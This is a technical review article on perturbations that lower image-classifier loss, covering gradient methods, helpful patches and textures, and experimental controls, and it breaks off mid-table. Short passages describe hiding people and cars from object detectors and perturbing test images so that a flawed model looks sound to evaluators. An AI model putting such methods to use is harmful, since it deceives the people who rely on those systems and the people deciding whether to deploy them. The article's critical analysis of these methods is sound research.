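# Perturbations that lower a classifier's loss, for recognition and for concealment

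## What a loss-lowering perturbation is

A loss-lowering perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that raises the probability the model gives to a chosen label. An optimisation procedure finds the change, usually using the model's gradients. Most research is on images, where the change may be a faint pattern over a whole photograph or a sticker on the object being photographed.

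The technique grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a seemingly identical one. Researchers usually make these examples by raising the model's error. Lowering the error takes the same mathematics and nearly the same code, and researchers have done it to make objects easier to recognise, to hide objects from detectors, to spoil photographs as training material and to show how a bad model could pass a test.

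### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, stored as a list of brightness values, and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has ten labels and images 32 pixels square. With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

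The loss is a single number for how badly those probabilities fit a given label. Nearly all the work in this field uses cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as the negative logarithm of the label's probability:

L(f(x), y) = −log p(y | x)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula works for any label y, including a wrong one. For example, a good classifier will have a large loss for a cat photograph on the label "truck".

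If the loss is below 0.69, the label has more than half the probability and must be the prediction. Above 0.69, it may or may not be the prediction, because when there are many labels, the most probable one can have much less than half the probability. A perturbation can therefore lower the loss considerably without changing the prediction.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss on labelled images. It uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. The same calculation can be done for the image while the weights stay fixed. The result, called the input gradient, has one number per brightness value, positive where brightening would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. A single backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 numbers.

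### Two directions on the same slope

Write d for the change to the image and ε (epsilon) for the budget, the largest change allowed. Most experiments apply the budget to each brightness value separately. A common choice is 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from black to full brightness, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, take from earlier studies as imperceptible to human observers. Other experiments cap the overall length of d instead. The ordinary attack then solves

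maximise L(f(x + d), y), with d inside the budget,

where y is the true label. A loss-lowering perturbation solves

minimise L(f(x + d), t), with d inside the budget,

where t is whichever label the person running the procedure has stated. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, print the two problems one after the other for the case where t is the true label, and in that case only "max" and "min" differ.

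An attacker needs the budget to keep the change from being noticed. Somebody who repaints a landing pad so that a drone can find it has nothing to hide, and Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* that helpful changes seldom have to be subtle. The designer still needs some limit for the result to mean anything because, as Salman and colleagues remark, a designer with precise control over every pixel could simply encode the right answer in the image.

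In *Brain-inspired Reverse Adversarial Examples* (2019), Ye, Tan and colleagues tested LeNet, a small image network, with random weights and no training. Its accuracy on handwritten digits was 10.57 per cent, about what guessing achieves with ten labels. Perturbing the images towards their true labels raised its accuracy to 87.27 per cent on the digits, and from 10.31 to 53.38 per cent on CIFAR-10. Since the network was untrained, the gain must have come from the labels used to optimise the perturbations. High accuracy on images perturbed this way is therefore poor evidence that a model is good.

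### What the stated label decides

When t is the true label, the perturbation helps the classifier recognize the input. This requires knowing the true label in advance, which is easy when making a stop sign but difficult in a phone app that receives a stranger's photo.

Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, use the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label, because people rarely label what they upload. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, do the same in a layer in front of the classifier, which shifts each incoming image towards the label the classifier already predicts. This defends against attacks by moving the image away from the boundary where the prediction would flip, so an attacker has to change it more. If the original prediction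 was wrong, the procedure will tend to entrench the error.

For an object detector, which draws boxes around things in a scene and labels each box, the desired output can also be no objects at all. *TOG* (2020) perturbs the image to lower the detector's loss for that output, so the detector misses the people and cars in the picture.

A wrong label can also serve as t, which produces a targeted attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, distinguishes untargeted attacks, which increase the classifier's loss on the true label, from targeted ones, which reduce its loss on a false label. Basic untargeted attacks on a dataset with many similar classes often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, so Kurakin and colleagues instead reduced the loss on the label the network considered least likely. Their method could make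 the network classify a dog as an aeroplane. Lowering the loss therefore does not in itself make a perturbation helpful, since the sign-maker and the attacker may run the same loop and differ only in their choice of t.

Lowering the loss on the true label does not guarantee a benefit either, because the effect depends on which data are changed. Huang and colleagues lower the loss of training images on their true labels, so that a network trained on them learns little it can use on ordinary images. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) lowers it on test images, which makes a flawed model look sound to whoever is deciding whether to deploy it. In both cases the perturbation favours the correct answer, as it does on an easily recognised road sign, but somebody is left with a worse model than they think they have.

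### One signed step

The simplest way to find d is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every brightness value by the whole budget. Run downhill, the rule is

d = −ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t))

The limit on the perturbation applies to each value separately, so moving one pixel less does not allow another to move more. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation would therefore move every value to its limit in whichever direction lowers the loss. The sign of each gradient entry gives that direction, so its size can be discarded.

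A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each brightness value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score, the logit z. The probability of the true label is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a negative logit means a wrong prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the signed step is exactly optimal for this model and that it shifts the logit by ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

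For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. If m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96, provided every value can change by the full ε without passing black or full brightness.

| | Logit | Probability of the true label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step uphill | −1.46 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
| Original image | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| One step downhill | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The downhill step turned a wrong answer into a right one, although each brightness value contributed only about 0.0003 to the logit. The step worked because all 3,072 contributions had the same sign. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the signs of the changes are chosen at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the downhill step's. Random noise of the same strength therefore has little effect in either direction.

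Real networks are not linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of the one-step attack lends this some support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that it did not hold. An image and its one-step adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the signed-gradient direction than along a random one. The linear example explains how a large number of tiny changes add up, but it is a poor guide to how far one can trust a gradient measured at the starting point.

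### Many small steps

The remedy is to take short steps and measure the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard tool. Its downhill form is

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x(k)), t)) ]

Here k counts the steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search starts from the original image or from a random point nearby. In an earlier version, Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level out of 255 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8.

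This kind of search could get stuck at a poor local optimum. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Their evidence applies only to maximizing the loss. When minimizing it, a simpler test is whether the loss gets close to zero, because cross-entropy cannot go lower. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) reversed the sign of the update and ran 100 steps against an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The average loss on the true label was already low, at about 0.2, and fell almost to zero.

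A loss of zero was harder to reach on adversarially trained networks. Each round of adversarial training searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Li and colleagues suggest that this flattens the loss around each image. Perturbations can neither raise nor lower a flatter loss as much, so training a model to resist attacks also makes loss-lowering perturbations less effective.

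In the linear example, the helpful perturbation is the harmful one with its signs reversed. Ye and colleagues call the two essentially symmetric, based on a two-dimensional toy problem, but the symmetry does not hold in full-sized networks. Li and colleagues measured the angle between uphill and downhill perturbations and found that the less robust the network, the closer the angle was to 90 degrees. The first steps from the same image are exact opposites, but the gradients at later steps soon differ.

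All of this requires access to the model's gradients, which is called the white-box setting. Alfarra and colleagues define the black-box setting as one where one can only submit inputs and read the outputs. One can then either estimate a useful direction from many queries or compute the perturbation on an accessible source model and hope that it transfers to the unseen model. Alfarra and colleagues use the term adaptive attack for an attack built against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

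### One idea under many names

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". Their abstract describes maximising the prediction error, but the procedure in the paper minimises the size of the change plus the loss on a chosen wrong label, so the field's first method already lowered a loss. The one-step attack that raises the loss followed in 2014. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to generate perturbations that raise accuracy, and called this the first attempt to show that such perturbations exist. Ye and colleagues (2019) and Pestana and colleagues (2021) made similar claims to be first. By then the idea had appeared in many places, usually under a new name. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, listed the three earlier searches for error-minimising perturbations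 they knew of, one for privacy and two on three-dimensional models of objects. The list omits both the 2017 and the 2019 work.

| Name in the literature | Work | Stated label | What receives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted adversarial example | Szegedy and colleagues; Kurakin and colleagues | A wrong label | Image at the time of use |
| Performance-enhancing perturbation | Yoo and colleagues | True label | Image at the time of use |
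| Reverse adversarial example | Ye and colleagues | True label | Image at the time of use |
| Unadversarial example | Salman and colleagues | True label | Surface of an object |
| Assistive signal | Pestana and colleagues | True label | Surface of an object, or an image |
| Amicable aid | Kim and colleagues | True label | Image at the time of use |
| Hypocritical example | Tao and colleagues | True label | Misclassified test image |
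| Error-minimising noise, unlearnable example | Huang and colleagues | True label | Training image |
| Collaborative example | Li and colleagues | True label | Any image; also used in training to harden a model |
| Anti-adversary | Alfarra and colleagues | Model's own prediction | Image just before classification |
| Preemptive robustification | Moon and colleagues | Model's own prediction | Image before upload |
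| Object-vanishing attack | *TOG* | No object | Image entering a detector |

All of these are loss-lowering perturbations, but their definitions differ slightly even where the stated label is the same. A hypocritical example must start out misclassified and end up correctly classified. An assistive image, as Pestana and colleagues formally define it, starts out correctly classified and keeps its label, while the classifier's confidence in that label rises. Collaborative examples can start out either way. A success rate reported under one name may therefore count cases that another definition excludes.

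## Changing an image so that it is classified correctly

The most direct use of a loss-lowering perturbation is to correct a classifier's mistakes. This is easy when the true label is known, because gradient descent nearly always finds a small change to the image that makes the classifier output that label. Without the label, a method must first infer it from the image, which is itself classification.

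### With the true label

The amicable aid of Kim and colleagues uses PGD to lower the loss on the true label. It takes N = 100 signed gradient steps of size ε/N on an image with brightness values between 0 and 1, and clips the values to that range after each step. It also projects the image back to within ε of the original, but this projection never changes anything because N steps of ε/N cannot move a value by more than ε. The budget ε therefore affects the result only by setting the step size.

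The weak aid uses ε = 0.05, which gives steps of 0.0005. This ε is about 1.6 times the usual budget of 8/255, but Kim and colleagues still regard the change as imperceptible. The strong aid uses ε = 10, which sets no limit on the change because brightness values only range from 0 to 1. This ε only affects the step size, which becomes 0.1, and the resulting images are unrecognisable to a person.

The experiments used three standard networks and the datasets CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 labels) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 labels).

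| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 72.30% | 100% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 78.79% | 100% | 97.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 68.89% | 100% | 99.48% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 71.59% | 100% | 77.59% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 76.15% | 100% | 87.62% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100% | 91.53% |

The weak aid corrected every error on all three networks and raised the average probability of the true label to 1.000. For example, VGG16 had mistaken an otterhound for a Dandie Dinmont terrier, and the weak aid corrected the classification.

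The strong aid did worse despite its larger budget. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the large change at each iteration, which makes the search harder. The larger budget cannot itself be the cause, since every image within 0.05 of the original is also within 10 of it. A step of 0.1 probably moves the image beyond the region where the gradient reliably predicts how the loss will change. Where the strong aid did succeed, it is hard to say that the classifier had recognised anything, because the object was no longer visible.

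### One change for many images

Kim and colleagues explain these results geometrically. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per brightness value. Most points in that space look like static, and natural images lie on a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold. The classifier assigns a label to every point, including those off the sheet, and so divides the whole space into decision regions, one for each label.

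An attack moves an image off the manifold of natural images and across a boundary into the wrong region. The aid also moves the image off the manifold, but keeps it inside the region of its true label, or moves it into that region if it started outside. A strongly aided image can therefore be far from any natural image and still be classified correctly. Kim and colleagues checked this by estimating the distance of aided CIFAR-100 images from the manifold, using nearby natural images as a stand-in for it. The distance grew with ε. This fits the explanation but does little to confirm it, since stronger random noise would also move an image further from the natural ones.

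The same picture explains why a universal aid, one fixed change that helps many images, is harder to find than a universal attack. The attack only has to push each image out of its own region, no matter where it lands, while the aid has to bring every image into its own correct region with the same displacement. If all the images are drawn at one point with their regions overlaid, the aid must end in the small area that all the regions share, whereas the attack can end anywhere outside them.

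To look for single perturbations that would help with many images, Kim and colleagues averaged the gradient over 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images that the classifier got right, over 1,000 that it got wrong, and over all 2,000. They then made the task easier by retraining the classifier on images modified using principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most variation to least. They kept the first 500, 800 or 1,000 components of each training image, replaced the next ten with noise ten times as strong as the natural variation there, and set the rest to zero.

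The noisy components do not help tell the labels apart, so training pushes the network to ignore them. Its decision boundaries then become closer to perpendicular to the sheet, and images can move further off the sheet before they leave their regions. This enlarges the area the regions share. Universal aids worked better on the retrained networks than on the original one, especially at large ε. However, Kim and colleagues tested each perturbation on the same images they had used to compute it, so the experiment does not show whether the perturbations would help with new images. Retraining also gives up much of the method's appeal, which is that it does not change the classifier.

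### Without the true label

Yoo and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce a helpful perturbation M using only the image I. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, receives J = I + M. A third network, the discriminator D, estimates from J whether the classifier will be right. The method needs true labels only during training.

For each training image, let g = 1 if the classifier labels J correctly and g = 0 if it does not. The discriminator's loss is

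L_D = ½ Σ [ g (D(J) − 1)² + (1 − g) D(J)² ]

which is small when D(J) is close to g. The generator's loss is

L_G = ½ Σ (D(J) − 1)² + γ · (average size of M)

which is small when the discriminator predicts success on every image and the perturbations are faint. The main experiments set γ to 0.0001, a light penalty on size. Training alternates between the two networks, and the true label enters only through g. Yoo and colleagues prove that the process would end with every image classified correctly if both networks had enough capacity and the discriminator reached its optimum at each step. They acknowledge that real generators and training sets fall short of this.

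They tested the method on STL-10, a collection of photographs with ten labels, and on parts of ImageNet. Some classifiers had trained only on the collection in question ("from scratch"). Others had first trained on ImageNet. The generator also came in two versions, because its first half, the encoder, was either a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-101. The STL-10 results were:

| Classifier | From scratch, alone | With ResNet-50 generator | With ResNet-101 generator | Pre-trained, alone | Pre-trained, with ResNet-101 generator |
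|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 52% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 83.4% | 94.6% |
| ResNet50 | 61% | 78.1% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| ResNet101 | 63% | 84.1% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet169 | 65% | 86.5% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

Both encoders had already trained on ImageNet, so the rise from 52 to 92.4 per cent came from pairing a VGG16 that had never trained on it with a network that had. A pre-trained ResNet50 alone classifies STL-10 with 92.0 per cent accuracy, about the same as the VGG16 and its ResNet-50 generator together. With the ResNet-101 generator, the pair scored 91.3 per cent, below the 93.0 per cent of a pre-trained ResNet101 alone. When the classifier had also trained on ImageNet, the gain shrank to between 0.5 and 1.6 points for every network except VGG16.

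Yoo and colleagues describe the perturbation as a summary of information from a large external dataset. They also noticed that perturbations for images of the same class looked alike, and that those for foxes had clearly different shapes from those for bugs. This is consistent with the generator recognising the animal and then adding a pattern that drives the classifier to the matching label.

### Where the answer comes from

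As with the untrained LeNet, the 100 per cent accuracy in Kim and colleagues' results reflects the labels supplied to the optimiser. Even a network trained on random labels can score 100 per cent on images altered this way. This is not a drawback for someone who already knows what an object is and wants a machine to assign it the right label.

Restricting a generator can make it less able to pass on an answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variational Positive-incentive Noise* that copying the image is a trivial solution for a generator with full control of the "noise". They therefore force the noise to average zero at every pixel and let the generator choose only its strength at each pixel. The generator can scramble a flower next to a butterfly, for instance, but it cannot draw a fixed pattern.

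Their generator takes a label as well as an image, and at test time the label is unknown. For each possible label, the procedure therefore adds the corresponding noise to the image and records the probability that the classifier gives that label. The label with the highest probability becomes the prediction. On classifiers with fixed weights, the gain in accuracy was below one percentage point in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, for example, went from 94.77 to 95.49 per cent. The exception was a rise from 93.84 to 95.99 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Yoo and colleagues used different datasets and generators, so the comparison is loose, but these small gains fit the suspicion that the large gains they reported came from a pattern encoding the generator's own classification of the image.

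One can also make the classifier more confident without using the label or the second recogniser. Confidence is usually measured by entropy, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) shows that, for images with a single label, minimising entropy amounts to raising the probability of the label that is already most likely. Minimising entropy therefore tends to reinforce mistakes, as the anti-adversary layer does.

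*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) gives an example in which the procedure adjusts the model's weights, not the image. Two runs on blurred images, which differed only in their random seed, ended with almost the same entropy, but the run with an entropy of 0.247 was 45.1 per cent accurate and the run with 0.241 was 34.6 per cent accurate.

The classifier's confidence may be a better guide when only a few kinds of change are possible. Rotating a photograph leaves far less room to push the classifier towards an arbitrary answer than changing thousands of pixels freely does. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) looks for a transformation, such as a rotation, that would undo earlier changes to a test image before a fixed classifier labels it. The search can use the classifier's own confidence or a separately learned measure of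 how natural the result is.

### Learned changes for frozen models

Much of the recent work on helpful input changes is called visual prompting, which aims to adapt a large pre-trained model to a new task without changing its weights. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey, separates learned prompts, which are optimised directly in pixel space, from generated prompts, where an auxiliary network can produce a separate one for each image. A learned prompt shared by every image in a task is a universal loss-lowering perturbation, and generating prompts with a network resembles Yoo and colleagues' method.

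A prompt that is the same for every image cannot contain the answer for any particular one. If it raises accuracy on new images, the model really has become better at the task. The gains are modest, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, compared such prompts with other ways of adapting two ImageNet-trained models, and averaged the accuracy over 19 datasets:

| Method | ResNet-101 | ViT-L/16 (a large vision transformer) |
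|---|---|---|
| One learned pixel change per task | 76.03% | 87.54% |
| Training only the final layer | 75.76% | 85.20% |
| One learned change at an inner layer | 80.45% | 89.17% |
| Training the whole model | 91.69% | 92.34% |

On the ResNet, changing the pixels was on average barely better than training the final layer, but the results varied widely between datasets. Changing the pixels was 14 points better on photographs of house numbers and 6 points worse on photographs of food. It also took almost twice as long to train and twice the memory, because training has to backpropagate through the whole network to the image. Anyone who can compute that gradient could usually train a new final layer instead. Pixel changes make more sense in the black-box setting, for which the survey also describes methods.

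Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026), in *Whispering to a Blackbox*, studied that setting using EasyOCR, a program that reads text in images. They ran a partly trained image-restoration network on 5,000 degraded pictures of text, with five random seeds for each. They kept the roughly 1,000 outputs on which EasyOCR did better and trained the network to reproduce them. They then refined the network by trial and error on a much larger set. The character error rate, roughly the share of characters the program gets wrong, fell from 0.772 to 0.691. With the best conventional filter, which evens out local contrast, the rate was 0.714.

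The improvement is small, and EasyOCR still got most characters wrong. The change to the image was also larger than the stated limit of 0.1 suggests, because that limit applies to each of five successive steps, so a pixel can move by up to half the brightness range. When the network took only one step, which keeps the whole change within 0.1, the error rate was 0.720, slightly worse than the filter's. The network also contains a large pre-trained vision encoder, which raises the same doubt as Yoo and colleagues' generator.

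### Controls for a claimed gain

The simplest control is random noise of the same size, which shows how much of a gain comes from disturbing the input at all. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), learned noise raised a detector's average accuracy by 6.5 points from 88.3 per cent, and ordinary Gaussian noise raised it by 2.0. The random noise has to match the learned noise in size. *Variational Positive-incentive Noise* includes a random-noise comparison for models trained together with the noise, but it adds strong random noise to a tenth of the pixels, however strong the learned noise is. On CIFAR-10 this cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 79.91 to 64.38 per cent, so the learned noise looks better than it might have against a matched control.

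Running the same procedure with a wrong label can help show where the correct answer came from, which a comparison with random noise cannot. If an optimiser can make the classifier label a cat as a truck as easily as it can correct a misclassified cat, its success with the true label provides no information about the cat. A generator can be tested by training it on consistently swapped labels, such as "truck" for every cat. If the classifier then labels new cats as trucks, the generator must itself be distinguishing cats from other things.

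The test should also use new images, since universal perturbations and generators can overfit the images used to make them. New images do not help when the optimiser computes a separate change for each image from that image's own label, because the procedure has already used the label that the test will score.

Correction and breakage rates show what an average accuracy hides. If a is the original accuracy, c the correction rate and b the breakage rate, the change in accuracy is

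(1 − a) · c − a · b

When a classifier is already accurate, breaking even a small share of its right answers can cancel the gain from correcting its errors. At 93 per cent accuracy, the share of errors corrected must be more than 13 times the share of right answers broken for accuracy to rise. The pre-trained ResNet101's rise from 93.0 to 94.2 per cent could mean that the generator corrected 17 per cent of the errors and broke no right answers, or equally that it corrected half of the errors and broke 2.5 per cent of the right answers. The difference matters to anyone who depends on particular images being classified correctly.

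An older experiment shows that a high correction rate can be badly misleading. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) studied whether small changes can correct errors a year before Yoo and colleagues called their work the first attempt. The fuller version, *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018), used 1,000 training photographs of faces and 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as wearing lipstick, which makes 40,000 decisions. Separate networks for each attribute got 36,210 right and 3,790 wrong.

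Their method pushes a network's score towards the threshold between yes and no until the decision flips. With changes too small to notice, it corrected 2,753 of the network's errors (72.6 per cent) but also flipped 13,268 of its correct decisions (36.6 per cent). Applying it to every image, without knowing which decisions were wrong, would have lowered accuracy from 90.5 to 64.2 per cent. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who knows that a decision is wrong also knows the true label.

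The last control is to use the same amount of computation to run a better classifier. The amicable aid needs 100 forward and backward passes per image. *Variational Positive-incentive Noise* tries every label in turn, which takes ten noisy predictions on CIFAR-10 and would take 1,000 on ImageNet. Yoo and colleagues' method runs an encoder and 13 further layers before the classifier. With a ResNet-101 encoder and a pre-trained ResNet101 classifier, this takes more computation than running two ResNet101s and averaging their outputs, so the method's 94.2 per cent should be compared with the accuracy of that average. A simpler alternative in their own results, a pre-trained DenseNet169, scored 95.4 per cent without any perturbation.

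## Designing objects and markings that are easy to recognise

The methods described so far change an image after a camera has taken it, and most of them need somebody to supply the true label. An object's owner already knows that label. A road engineer can repaint a stop sign before any camera sees it, but cannot retrain the software in passing cars. Salman and colleagues therefore keep the classifier fixed and change the object. In a Microsoft article about the work, they explain that the usual remedies, such as training on more varied images, often fail in snow, fog and other conditions the training did not cover.

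### From pixels to surfaces

PGD can set every brightness value of an image exactly, but the result works only on that image. The owner of an object controls only the colours of one surface, and a printer will not reproduce all of them accurately. Their appearance in a photograph also depends on the camera's distance and angle, the light, the weather and the rest of the scene. Changes as small as 8/255 of the brightness range would probably be lost in printing and photography, so designers of helpful markings usually limit the area of the marking and let its colours vary freely.

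Nobody knows in advance how the object will appear, so the designer minimises the average loss over many possible appearances:

minimise over p the average of L(f(A(x, p, T)), t)

Here p is the marking, x is a photograph or background, T is a random choice of position, angle and scale, and A puts the marking into the picture. This method is called expectation over transformation, and researchers developed it to make attacks work on real objects.

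A marking made this way is a universal perturbation, but it is much easier to find than the universal aids for mixed collections of images. A marking for coffee pots only has to move images into one class's region, so it can be any pattern that the classifier strongly associates with coffee pots.

### Making a patch

To make a patch for tigers, Salman and colleagues start with a square of random colours and repeat four steps:

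1. Draw a batch of training photographs and keep those labelled "tiger".
2. Give the patch a random rotation, size and position, and paste it over each photograph.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on "tiger" with respect to the colours of the patch.
4. Move each colour value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If m is a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, the second and fourth steps are

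x′ = x · (1 − T(m)) + T(p) · T(m)

p ← p − η · sign(∇ₚ L(f(x′), t))

where η is the step size. The gradient can pass back through the pasting because rotating, resizing and shifting a patch are simple operations on its pixels. Each patch went through the training data 30 times, but most of the improvement came within the first ten.

The patch can land anywhere in the photograph, including on the background or over the tiger's face. Salman and colleagues would have preferred to place it only on the object, but most classification datasets do not record where the object is.

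### Making a texture

To design a texture that covers an object's whole surface, the designer needs a 3D model of the object, called a mesh, and some background images. At each step, a graphics program wraps the mesh in the current texture and draws it in a random position and orientation over a random background. The classifier labels the resulting picture, and the texture is then adjusted slightly to reduce the loss.

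The difficulty is that most graphics programs do not provide a gradient. Salman and colleagues get round this by drawing the mesh a second time with a texture that contains its own coordinates instead of colours. Each pixel in this second picture records which point of the texture it came from. They can then build a simplified picture, x_copy, in which every pixel on the object is a plain copy of one texture pixel. They combine it with the proper rendering, x_render:

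x′ = x_copy − constant(x_copy) + x_render

The function "constant" leaves the values unchanged but blocks the gradient. The first two terms cancel, so the classifier receives the proper rendering, while the gradient flows back only through the copy. If a texture pixel appears at five places in the picture, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those places.

The approximation ignores lighting. A texture pixel in deep shadow gets as large a gradient as it would in full sun, even though changing it would hardly alter the image. The loss is still correct because it is computed from the full rendering.

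### Results on photographs

In the main experiment, Salman and colleagues added patches to ImageNet test photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. A patch 50 pixels square, covering about 5 per cent of a 224-by-224 image, raised accuracy by 26.3 points. They then degraded the patched photographs in 15 ways, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. On the degraded photographs, patches of the same size raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average, although neither the patches nor the classifier had been trained on these corruptions. Accuracy rose steadily as the patches grew from 1 per cent of the picture to 45 per cent.

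Each class has its own patch, so the patch reveals the label, much as the pixel changes did in the previous section. The experiment also shows that a sticker associated with "tiger" still works when fog has degraded it.

Any sticker that carries the label might do the same job, so the comparisons with other stickers matter. Salman and colleagues tried four:

- **A QR code for each class**, read by standard QR software. Its accuracy did not come close to that of the optimised patches. The comparison is a little unfair, because a QR reader that cannot decode the square has nothing else to go on, while a classifier still has the rest of the photograph.
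- **The training image with the lowest loss in its class**, shrunk and used as a patch. This tests whether optimisation adds anything to pasting in a very clear picture of a tiger. They consider it the most relevant comparison but give the results only as charts, without stating a margin.
- **A random training image of the class**, which did worse than the lowest-loss image.
- **A fixed square of random noise for each class**, with a new classifier trained to use it. This did worse than the optimised patches on every corruption, even though the classifier had adapted to the pattern.

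### Results in simulation

To test textures, Salman and colleagues used AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for drones and cars. They wrapped a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck in optimised textures and viewed each from 1,000 camera positions at each of five places in a simulated city. The classifier did consistently better on the optimised textures than on the originals, in clear conditions and in simulated snow and fog. Because the simulator made dark objects hard to see, they also tested a plain white warplane. The classifier did worse on it than on the original, so a lighter colour cannot explain the gain.

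The landing experiment is the most interesting of the simulations because the correct output was different for every picture, so the pattern could not simply encode it. A network estimated a drone's horizontal position relative to a landing pad, using images from a camera pointing down. Salman and colleagues trained the network on simulated images from a collection of 20,000, then optimised the surface of the pad to reduce the network's squared error. A controller turned each estimate into a velocity until the drone was above the centre of the pad. With the optimised pad, the drone landed faster and more often in the right place, including in heavy fog. However, the experiment was run only in a simulator, and the pad was made for that one network.

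### Printed patches

To test real objects, Salman and colleagues printed four patches on an ordinary inkjet printer and taped them to a toy racing car, a toy warplane, a coffee pot and an eggnog container. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 camera positions, once with the patch and once without. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
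|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| All four | 27 of 72 (38%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |

The overall gain is large, but the racing car accounts for more than half of it. The classifier recognised only three more photographs of the coffee pot. If a patch had no effect and three photographs changed, all three would change for the better one time in eight. The experiment also had no printed control, so it does not show how much a sticker with an ordinary picture of a racing car would have helped.

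It is unclear which network produced the patches. The appendix states that a ResNet-18 scored the photographs. The printed patches came from the ImageNet experiment, for which the main text gives ResNet-50 and the appendix captions give the smaller ResNet-18. The size of the gain suggests ResNet-18. The ResNet50 in Kim and colleagues' experiments was already right on 76.15 per cent of ImageNet, which leaves no room for another 26.3 points unless that figure is a relative increase.

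Salman and colleagues probably made the printed patches on a ResNet-18. That network's weights came from their own earlier project, while the weights of the network that scored the photographs came from a public software library. The patches therefore seem to have worked on a network with the same design but different weights, which is a mild form of transfer.

### Assistive signals

Pestana and colleagues first tried their assistive signals on 5,000 flat images from ImageNet, using the true labels. Accuracy rose from 68.7 to 89.8 per cent on VGG16 and from 85.9 to 95.2 per cent on InceptionV3, but fell from 80.3 to 77.6 per cent on ShuffleNetV2. A search that uses the true label should not lower accuracy, so the search probably went wrong on ShuffleNetV2, perhaps because its steps were too large.

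Their main interest was in 3D objects. They used a renderer that does provide gradients, which let them optimise a patch over many viewing angles and lighting conditions at once. They compared these patches with ones optimised on flat photographs, using five 3D models seen from three angles under different lighting. The table gives the number of views that DenseNet121 classified correctly and, in brackets, the average probability it assigned to the right label in those views:

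| 3D model | No patch | Patch made on flat photographs | Patch made on 3D renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 3 of 3 (0.67) | 3 of 3 (0.69) | 3 of 3 (0.92) |
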